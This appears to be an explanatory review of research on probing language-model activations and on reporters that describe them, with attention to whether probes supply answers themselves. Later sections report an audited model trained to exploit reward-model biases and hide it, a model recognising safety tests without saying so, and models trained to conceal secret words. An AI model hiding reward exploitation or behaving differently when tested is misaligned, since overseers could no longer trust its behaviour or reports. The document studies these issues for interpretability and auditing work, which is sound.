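In Chameleon-7B, a probe with access to all the activations told the two kinds of question apart perfectly at each of the 32 layers, but removing the direction made a large difference only at some layers. Removing it at layer 5 reduced accuracy on the walks from 47.2% to 34.0%, while removing it at layer 20 left accuracy at 48.0%. In a separate run, removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the walks by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on the logical expressions by 5.6 points.

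The probe could have reached perfect accuracy from vocabulary alone, because questions about walks contain words like "left" and "forward", while the logical expressions contain words like "True" and "False". The measurements of the walks are also weak evidence, because the model was already doing slightly worse than the roughly 50% it would get by guessing between the two possible answers. Some of the drop could come from the model giving fewer usable answers rather than from losing track of the walker.

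Results from Qwen3-VL-8B are clearer evidence that the most readable direction need not be the one the model uses. At layer 8, the direction v separated the two kinds of question with only 54.0% accuracy, while randomly chosen directions averaged 82.5%. Yet removing v there lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points, from 82.2%, and slightly improved performance on a logic task.

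Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to predict where the walker ended up. In a model called Emu3, a probe predicted whether the endpoint was ahead of or behind the start with 90.4% accuracy, against 67% for always giving the more common answer. But Emu3 answered only 12–18% of the questions about the walks correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has the information but fails to use it. This may overstate what Emu3 has computed. The probe worked best at the embedding layer, where the model's processing begins, so its accuracy may come from clues in the wording rather than from a position that the model had worked out.

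A lack of effect from removing a direction can also have several explanations. In one pathway of the BAGEL model, a probe could read the direction with about 73% accuracy, but removing it didn't selectively harm spatial reasoning. Removing 16 directions at once did more damage, but it harmed the control tasks even more than the spatial ones. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the pathway mixes spatial information with information the model needs for other tasks.

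An inspector would face the same difficulty with the AI that controls the valve. If she removes its estimate of the tank pressure and the AI still operates the valve as before, it may not have been using the pressure, or it may have a second copy of the estimate that she hasn't found.

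## Language models that answer wrongly while a probe finds the right answer

Several research groups use decodability as a working definition of knowledge. They find questions that a language model answers wrongly, train a probe that gets the right answers from the model's activations, and conclude that the model knows more than its answers suggest. This conclusion follows only if the probe could not have supplied the answers itself. How to rule that out depends on where the answer comes from.

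### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Whether 23 + 45 equals 78 is a prompt fact, because the prompt contains everything needed to settle it. Who wrote an obscure novel is a weight fact, because the prompt gives only the title and the author's name has to come from the network's weights, where training stored it.

When a fact can be worked out from the prompt, the probe may learn a procedure for doing so that also works on new prompts, so researchers have to limit how much the probe can compute.

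When a fact is stored in a model's weights, the probe's computing power hardly matters, because no calculation on a novel's title will produce its author. The probe can supply the name itself only if it learned the name from its training labels, so the main precaution is to keep the tested facts out of those labels. An unrestricted probe could have every author's name built in, but training can't produce such a probe from examples that never mention those authors.

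Many questions fall between the two. A probe that was not trained on a particular city may still classify it as being in the Southern Hemisphere because its name is Portuguese and Brazil has more cities than Portugal.

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

In an early experiment of this kind, described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models with between 410 million and 12 billion weights, each separately on 12 sets of two-choice questions. They trained the models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake if it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only when its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78. When asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, he answers yes if it is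 in the Eastern Hemisphere.

They then trained linear probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to read either one. A reporter trained only on videos that people can check could likewise learn either direct translation or human simulation. Bob's prompts show which one the probe learned, because a probe that reads the output will repeat Bob's mistakes.

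Mallen and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The floor was the AUC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling was that of a probe trained and tested on Alice's. The share of the gap recovered is

(AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best method, which uses the activations for both possible answers to a question, recovered 89% of the gap. When trained on Alice's easiest quarter of the questions and tested on Bob's hardest quarter, the probe recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, their outputs sometimes matched Bob's answers instead.

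The best method did about equally well on both kinds of fact, recovering 92% of the gap for addition and 91% for hemispheres. The percentages for capitals and authors mean little, because the models barely learned Bob's mistakes, so the floor was close to the ceiling.

The probes probably didn't do the arithmetic themselves. A weighted sum of the digits can compute a + b − c, which is zero when the statement a + b = c is true. When the statement is false, the result can be positive or negative, and a linear probe has only one threshold, so it can't separate zero from the values on both sides. The model must have done at least part of the comparison. For hemispheres, the probe could have used clues in the names, though it would have needed many of them to do this well.

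The experiment is weaker evidence that the models used the information the probes decoded. Mallen and colleagues changed the activations so that a probe's classification flipped between "true" and "false", then observed the effect on the models' answers. Changing activations along the direction found by logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, had much less effect than changing them along the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. The effects were also fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes generalized best.

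Another, more basic limitation is that each quirky model had learned to answer correctly whenever the prompt mentioned Alice, so it had a mechanism for the truth that a probe could find. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that another model might always use a mechanism that agrees with the truth only on questions people can check. A probe trained on those questions could then fail on the rest, as a human simulator would.

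### Ranking answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied facts stored in the weights of models that nobody had trained to make mistakes. They asked three models, each with seven to nine billion weights, about 1,700 questions on who wrote a book, who is married to whom, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. They chose these topics because the answers are harder to guess than, for example, a capital city, of which there are only about 200.

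They define knowledge relative to a method of scoring answers. A model's knowledge of a question, K, is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it generates the answer, or the probability that it labels the answer correct when asked. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the activations for the question followed by the answer. If the probe gives a higher K than any external score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

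For each question, the researchers collected the model's most likely answer and 1,000 sampled answers, then added the correct answer from their dataset if it was missing. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of labeling it correct | Probe |
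|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. The probability of generating an answer ranks three pairs correctly, so K is 3/8. The model's own labels rank five correctly, with the tie between Volvo Buses and BMW Group counting as a failure. The probe ranks all eight correctly. But it gives all six answers scores below 0.5, so it would have rejected all of them if it had judged each one separately with a threshold of 0.5.

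The probe gave a higher average K than the best external score for every model and topic. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 samples. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also excluded questions where the model had produced the correct answer in other words or had at least a 1% chance of generating it.

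In their definition, Gekhman and colleagues ruled out fitting the probe to the fact being tested, so they removed the test questions from the probe's training data. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that nobody who was the subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse, because learning whom Ann married would also reveal whom her husband married.

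They also tried to keep the probe from learning to recognize familiar questions, which it might do if its correct examples came from questions the model could answer and its incorrect ones from questions the model couldn't. They therefore used 2,000 questions the model had answered correctly, and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer the same model had produced.

With these precautions, a linear probe seems unlikely to have contributed the fact that Volvo Buses makes the B58, but it might have contributed clues about wording. The correct training answers all matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from sampling with unusually high randomness. A probe could learn to prefer answers that look like dataset entries, which would help it rank the ones the researchers added by hand.

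The probe also reads activations from a prompt that already contains the candidate answer. Its success shows that the model can recognize the answer, much as someone may recognize a name they couldn't recall, but not that the activations contained the answer when the model was trying to produce it. By K's standard the model knows the fact either way, but a reporter that had to produce the answer itself would need activations that contained it without the prompt supplying it.

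### A model that answers yes every time

A model can also answer wrongly because it turns a good internal judgement into a bad choice of word. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found an extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, which tests a fact about the prompt, namely whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. They define how well a model knows this as how well a linear observer can predict it from the activations, which they describe in terms of V-information and measure by AUC.

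Researchers showed the small model Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 conclusions. Half were valid, and each of the others had a single change that made it invalid, such as swapping which of two software components had passed its tests. The model answered "yes" every time. The arguments had 30 logical structures. The researchers trained the probe on 29 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each structure.

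| Basis for the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Qwen's answers | 0.500 |
| Activations of a general-purpose text encoder | 0.642 |
| Word overlap between premises and conclusion | 0.759 |
| Qwen's yes-no margin | 0.887 |
| Linear probe on Qwen's activations | 0.964 |
| Linear probe using another model, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.990 |

The margin is Qwen's output score for "yes" minus its score for "no". It was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was positive for all 1,200 conclusions, so Qwen always answered "yes". The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the threshold from zero to a value fitted on other structures raised Qwen's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

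Villuri and colleagues propose three diagnoses for a model whose answers carry no information about a fact:

1. Miscalibration: the margin ranks cases well, but all the margins fall on the same side of the threshold. One adjustment to the threshold can repair the answers.
2. Concealment: a probe finds the fact, but the margin does not. Changing the threshold won't help, and someone has to read the internal activations.
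3. Absence: neither the probe nor the margin finds the fact.

Qwen's main problem was miscalibration. The probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's, and only this improvement required access to the activations. In models with four and eight billion parameters, the difference shrank to about 0.01.

In another task, the model had to work out where an ant ended up after four to six moves on a grid. The margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581. Villuri and colleagues classify this result as absence. With only two or three moves, the probe reached 0.704 and the margin 0.587. "Absence" here means only that a linear probe can't decode the answer. A linear probe also failed to decode the colours of the discs in Othello-GPT.

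They conclude from these results that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the model's output scores. This seems right for their own task, but miscalibration can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. K depends only on how a score ranks answers, so adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change it. K for the external scores therefore already included anything that a better threshold could recover.

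### How much the probe worked out

Word overlap and the text encoder scored far below the probe, so the validity of a conclusion was not obvious from the surface of the text. The encoder's low score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a general-purpose encoder compresses a passage into 768 numbers and may lose the details that determine validity.

Villuri and colleagues ran a more informative check by removing the premises. A probe given only the conclusion still had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for a matched probe given both. Nobody can judge whether a conclusion follows without the premises, so the first probe must have relied on oddities in the conclusion itself, such as an unexpected "not". When the invalid conclusions used the same words with the roles reversed, its AUC fell to 0.592, while the AUC of the probe with the premises was still 0.915. These cases are the best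 evidence that Qwen had compared the conclusion with the premises.

They also show how easily a probe can seem to reveal hidden knowledge when the visible text gives the same information. When models wrote their own conclusions, a predictor that used ten visible features of the text, such as its length, did at least as well as the probes. For the model with four billion weights, the text predictor had an AUC of 0.947 on the strictest labels, compared with 0.818 for the activations. The models' mistakes were often incomplete sentences, so the visible text was enough to identify them.

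### When another model's activations reveal the same fact

The highest score in the table came from a different model, Phi. Villuri and colleagues conclude that "the computation is model-general". The paper describes the probe as trained on Qwen's "structures" and applied to Phi's activations, but it is unclear which model's activations were used for training. A linear probe fitted to one model can't be applied directly to another whose layers have a different number of activations. Most likely, they fitted a new probe to Phi's activations for the same arguments.

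On that reading, the result shows that a linear probe can easily decode validity from both models. It doesn't show that they compute validity in the same way, or that Qwen fails to compute it. Subtracting Phi's score as a baseline would give Qwen a negative knowledge score (0.964 − 0.990 = −0.026) merely because Phi scored higher. A baseline should lack the ability being measured, and Phi answered 92.1% of the questions correctly.

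The comparison does test whether the information can be decoded from only one model. For a prompt fact, we should expect that it can often be decoded from others too, since any model that can do the logic may represent the result. An inspector who wants to know whether a conclusion is valid could then use Phi without examining Qwen's activations. But a probe on Phi's activations, however accurate, can't show whether Qwen had worked out the answer.

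Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made this comparison for a fact that does concern a particular model: whether it will answer a given question correctly. They trained linear probes on the activations that the question produced in that model and in other models. Across all the questions, another model's activations generally predicted the model's success about as well as its own activations did. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe trained on another model's activations could do well by predicting whether that other model would succeed.

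A difference appeared when the same probes were tested only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% in every comparison on factual questions, but none in mathematics. This fits the distinction between prompt facts and weight facts. The difficulty of a mathematical problem is available to any model that reads it, but whether a model can name a book's author depends on its own training. The advantage is small, though, and a probe that predicts success shows only that the model can probably produce the name, not what the name is.

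### Removing a fact from the weights

A second model is also an imperfect control for facts stored in the weights, because it may have learned the same fact from similar text. *LUMOS* (2026) criticizes probing studies for rarely checking what was in a model's training data. One could control for this by training two copies of a model and including text about the author of an invented novel in only one copy's training data. If the same probing method picks out the author's name in that copy and does no better than chance in the other, the name must have come from the weights.

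In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) made a similar comparison in reverse, by removing facts from models that had them. The probe is given a question with several possible answers and picks the one for which the model's activations most resemble those for correct answers to other questions. After unlearning, a form of training meant to make a model forget selected material, the probe did no better on that material than on questions the model had never been able to answer. If the probe had been supplying the answers itself, it should have kept doing so after unlearning.

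This is good evidence that the probe's success depended on the model, but not that the facts were gone from the model. One of the unlearning methods works by disrupting the activations for the selected material, and light retraining can bring back some of what such methods remove. A probe that reads only activations would then fail to find the answer even though the weights still held part of it.

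## Language models that describe another model's activations

A linear probe is trained on labeled examples to answer a single question. Researchers have also built reporters out of large language models. A reporter receives the activations of another model, the target, and describes them or answers questions about them in English. With its billions of weights and broad general knowledge, it is the closest practical equivalent to a probe without limits. Anthropic, an AI company that helped develop one of these systems, gives an example of the risk. A target may represent several facts about a user without inferring from them that the user is Irish. A reporter trained to guess nationalities could make that inference itself, and people would then wrongly attribute it to the target.

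### Inserting activations into a prompt

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target and train it to answer questions about activations. The copy's prompt names the layer that the activations came from, then has a row of placeholders and a question, such as whether the text is positive. At each placeholder, after the copy's second layer, they add one list of activations from the target. If h is the copy's own list at that point and v is the target's, the new list is

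h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v, treated as an arrow in space. The formula keeps the direction of v and rescales it to the length of h, so activations from different layers arrive with about the same strength.

The training set has about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle predicts the words that came before or after the activations it receives. In another 336,000, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the remaining 64,000, it answers questions about an instruction given to the target, such as to talk like a pirate. All the activations come from the original target, not from versions trained further.

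An oracle could do well on much of this training by working out which words the target was reading and answering from them. Researchers call this text inversion. An oracle that relied on it entirely would provide no information beyond what could be learned from reading the prompt.

### Rebuilding the activations from a description

Question-answering data requires someone to know the right answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by training two models together, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a list of activations in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs describing them. The reconstructor is trained to reproduce the activations from those paragraphs alone. A description counts as good if the reconstruction is close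 to the original.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the target model. They are first trained on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each position. Then the verbalizer writes descriptions, and reinforcement learning favours those that lead to the closest reconstructions. Reconstructions are scored by the share of variance they explain, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activations and 1 if it is perfect. The score was typically 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries and reached 0.6–0.8 by the end of training.

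Accurate reconstruction doesn't rule out text inversion either. The activations are computed from the text, and the reconstructor starts as a copy of the layers that computed them, so a description that just quoted the text should allow a very good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find some quoting, though a description is too short to quote all of a long text. They also acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests they used to track the verbalizer's progress.

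A description can identify the activations and still contain false claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used one system's reconstructor to judge which of several descriptions best fitted a list of activations. The reconstructor ranked the verbalizer's own description above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description with one false claim, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time in 35 comparisons. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from guessing. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence for any single sentence in the description, including a sentence about what the target model knows.

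### Questions that the text alone can answer

The obvious check is to put the same questions to a model that sees the text but not the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using six sets of questions from earlier evaluations of reporters, such as what a country's currency is or which company makes a product. They tested a reporter trained on questions about hidden instructions, and Patchscopes, a method that inserts activations into a model without special training. The target, the reporter and the text-only baseline all started from the same model. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

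| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reporter | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The activations gave no overall advantage. If the text mentions the United States, a reporter needs to recover only the country's name, because it already stores the fact that Americans use dollars. An unrestricted probe containing a table of capital cities would succeed in the same way.

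Li and colleagues also showed that text inversion is feasible by training a model to reconstruct texts from one layer of Llama's activations. They passed its imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama, which averaged 0.64 on the six sets, while the trained reporter averaged 0.61 from the same layer. The reporter's scores are therefore not evidence that it does more than invert the text, though the comparison doesn't prove that it works this way.

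### Invented people

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of people who don't exist. In one dataset, each person's country, favourite food and other attributes fit the stereotypes associated with their name. In another, they shuffled the attributes. In a third, the people and attributes were fantasy inventions.

With the stereotyped biographies, the trained reporter named the right country 72% of the time, and the text-only baseline 36%. With the shuffled biographies, the scores fell to 3% and 2%. When the reporter received activations from the target trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned, so its 72% score may not reflect knowledge read from the target. With the fantasy biographies, every method scored zero.

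The researchers then trained the reporter on fantasy biographies too, using a version with at most ten possible values for each attribute. They also tried this better-informed reporter on an ordinary Llama that had never seen the biographies. These are averages over the six attributes:

| Target trained on the biographies | Reporter trained on the biographies | Trained reporter | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
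| Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| No | Yes | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Both methods did slightly better with the target that had not seen the biographies once the reporter had seen them. The comparison is rough because the zeros come from the earlier version, which had more possible values, and a reporter that had learned the possible values could guess some answers correctly. Still, these scores are not evidence that the correct answers came from the target.

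The zeros are weaker evidence that reporters can't read a target's knowledge. A reporter that has never encountered an invented word would have difficulty producing it, even if the activations represented it clearly. The activations may also have contained little to read, since a linear probe averaged only 0.25 in the version with few possible values. A target that has read a person's name doesn't need to retrieve her favourite food until someone asks about it, so the fact may be in the weights but not yet in the activations.

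Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled dataset and got somewhat better results with their broader training. From a prompt containing only a name, their oracles gave the right attribute about 14% of the time for three open models, compared with about 5% for reporters without the training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open models themselves answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, but they were close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

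### A secret word in the weights

The Taboo experiment makes it much harder for the reporter to supply the answer. In the word game Taboo, a player gives hints about a word without saying it. Researchers had trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play, each with its own secret word, such as "moon" or "gold". The word never appeared in the training data, so each copy had to learn it indirectly. Karvonen and colleagues gave each copy prompts such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", then passed the copy's activations to the oracle and asked the oracle for the secret word.

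The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. A reporter that saw only the prompt would have no evidence of which word was correct. Even with the list of 20 words, it would be right for one copy in 20, or 5%, if it named the same word each time. The oracle was trained only on activations from the original Gemma, so nothing in its training linked a particular copy with "moon".

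In Taboo, the correct answer depends on which target model supplies the activations, even though the prompt stays the same. Answers in an ordinary question set are the same for every model, so a reporter could have learned them elsewhere. Taboo's secrets are also common English words, which avoids the problem that the fantasy biographies created.

In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used three copies of each of four models, with one copy trained to hide the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They described the copies' activations with verbalizers made for the original models. They looked at positions in the user's message and the surrounding formatting, where the text was identical for all three copies of a model, so a verbalizer that only reconstructed the text would have given the same descriptions for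 all three. The descriptions named the word that the copy was trained to hide at 12–25% of these positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

Such comparisons also show which words a reporter tends to use regardless of the activations. In a similar experiment, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 40% of one model's descriptions mentioned "book" when the right word was something else. A correct answer of "book" would therefore be weak evidence that the model had read the word from the activations.

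Another task in *Activation Oracles* is less convincing. The target receives a secret instruction in base64, a standard way of rewriting text in other characters, and learns to follow it without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. Base64 has no key, so a capable reporter could reconstruct the encoded text and decode it without the target's help, although Karvonen and colleagues say that the prompt alone can't reveal the secret.

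Even Taboo shows only where the information came from. The activations might represent a set of hints, such as night, tides and craters, from which the reporter infers "moon". Suppose researchers trained one copy of a model to keep the number 8051 secret and another to keep 7031 secret, then asked a reporter for the smaller prime factor of each. The reporter could read each number from the activations, factor it, and answer 83 for one copy and 79 for the other. The answers would depend on the target, although neither copy had factored anything. This problem matters less for the secret word itself, because a copy that gives good hints for "moon" must have something that guides its hints as the word would.

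### Taking the activations away

These experiments suggest testing any reporter by comparing its score when given only the prompt with its score when also given the activations the target computed from that prompt. Any improvement is the activations' contribution. This is conditional probing with the prompt as the baseline and a language model as the probe.

Denamganaï argues that a monitor reading activations can outperform one reading the transcript only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. That holds if the monitors have unlimited compute. Real monitors have limited compute, so activations can help them even with a claim that the transcript settles. If a target model had somehow factored a 2,048-bit number given in its prompt, a monitor could read the factors from the activations, while a monitor with only the prompt could not feasibly find them.

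The test is fair only if the reporter without activations is as capable and as well trained as the one with them. Part of the gap between 72% and 36% for the stereotyped biographies reflects answering style. Li and colleagues counted an answer only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and the trained reporter had learned to answer briefly, while the baseline often rambled. Blanking out the activations given to a trained reporter isn't a fair test either, because it was never trained on such inputs and may produce nonsense. A better baseline would go through the same training with the text in place of the activations.

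The reporter that keeps the activations also needs them from enough positions. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked oracles why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. An oracle that received only the last position's activations scored 1.26 out of 5. With the last 50 positions it scored 2.10, higher than the target model scored when answering from the full text. On another task, the same oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "no", but its margin between "yes" and "no" ranked the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this, as it would have missed the information in Qwen's yes-no margin.

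Bauer and colleagues also built new training questions to discourage text inversion. Another language model splits the target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the text of the first part. The oracle gets activations from the first part only. With this and other changes, its score on their new benchmark, AObench, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. This is a sensible design, but it relies on the question-writing model's judgment of what is hard. Giving the questions and the text of the first part to a strong reader would be a better test.

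Checking whether repeated attempts agree is also a simple way to catch unreliable answers. In the Taboo experiment, an oracle named the right word 46.6% of the time. Among answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% were right, but these made up just 19.4% of the cases. This check filters out random guesses, but it would not filter out a reporter's tendency to say "book", or a fact that the reporter had already learned in training.

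### Facts that both models know

The test can't show whether the target knows a fact that the reporter also knows. Llama surely knows that Americans use dollars, but so does a reporter built from Llama, which answers just as well without the activations. Subtraction therefore gives the activations a contribution of zero whether or not the target knows the fact. Li and colleagues suggest using questions on which the two models disagree and checking whether the reporter's answer changes when it is given the target's activations. That works for those questions, but two similar models know mostly the same facts.

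The difficulty is greatest when the verbalizer is a copy of the model it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on fabricated documents about a University of Oxford study, which supposedly listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit many of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to reward-model bias and sometimes named the Oxford study, and they helped an auditing agent find the cause of the behavior without access to the documents.

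The verbalizer's own training didn't include those documents, but the researchers had built it from the audited model, so its weights already contained traces of them. It might have received activations about a recipe with chocolate and added the Oxford study from its own weights. This hardly matters to an auditor, since the audited model also learned whatever the verbalizer retains from the documents, but it matters for the claim that the model was thinking about the biases when it wrote the recipe. Researchers could check by giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku writing the same recipe. If it still mentioned the Oxford study, the mention would have come from the verbalizer.

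The same caution applies to a finding about safety tests. The verbalizer's descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 often recognized that it was being tested without saying so. On ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed such awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model's written output never did. But a good reader can often recognize a test from the prompt, and a verbalizer that reconstructed part of the prompt might too. When the researchers added a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations, the descriptions showed more awareness, and when they subtracted it, less. This shows that the descriptions respond to the activations, but not that the model had formed the belief before the researchers intervened.

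An edit that changes the model's behaviour is better evidence. In one experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description, used the reconstructor to turn the change into a direction, and added that direction to the model's activations at one position in the prompt. Opus then chose odd numbers much more often than after a random change. The edit did not mention which number to choose, so the model had to infer that. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public interface.
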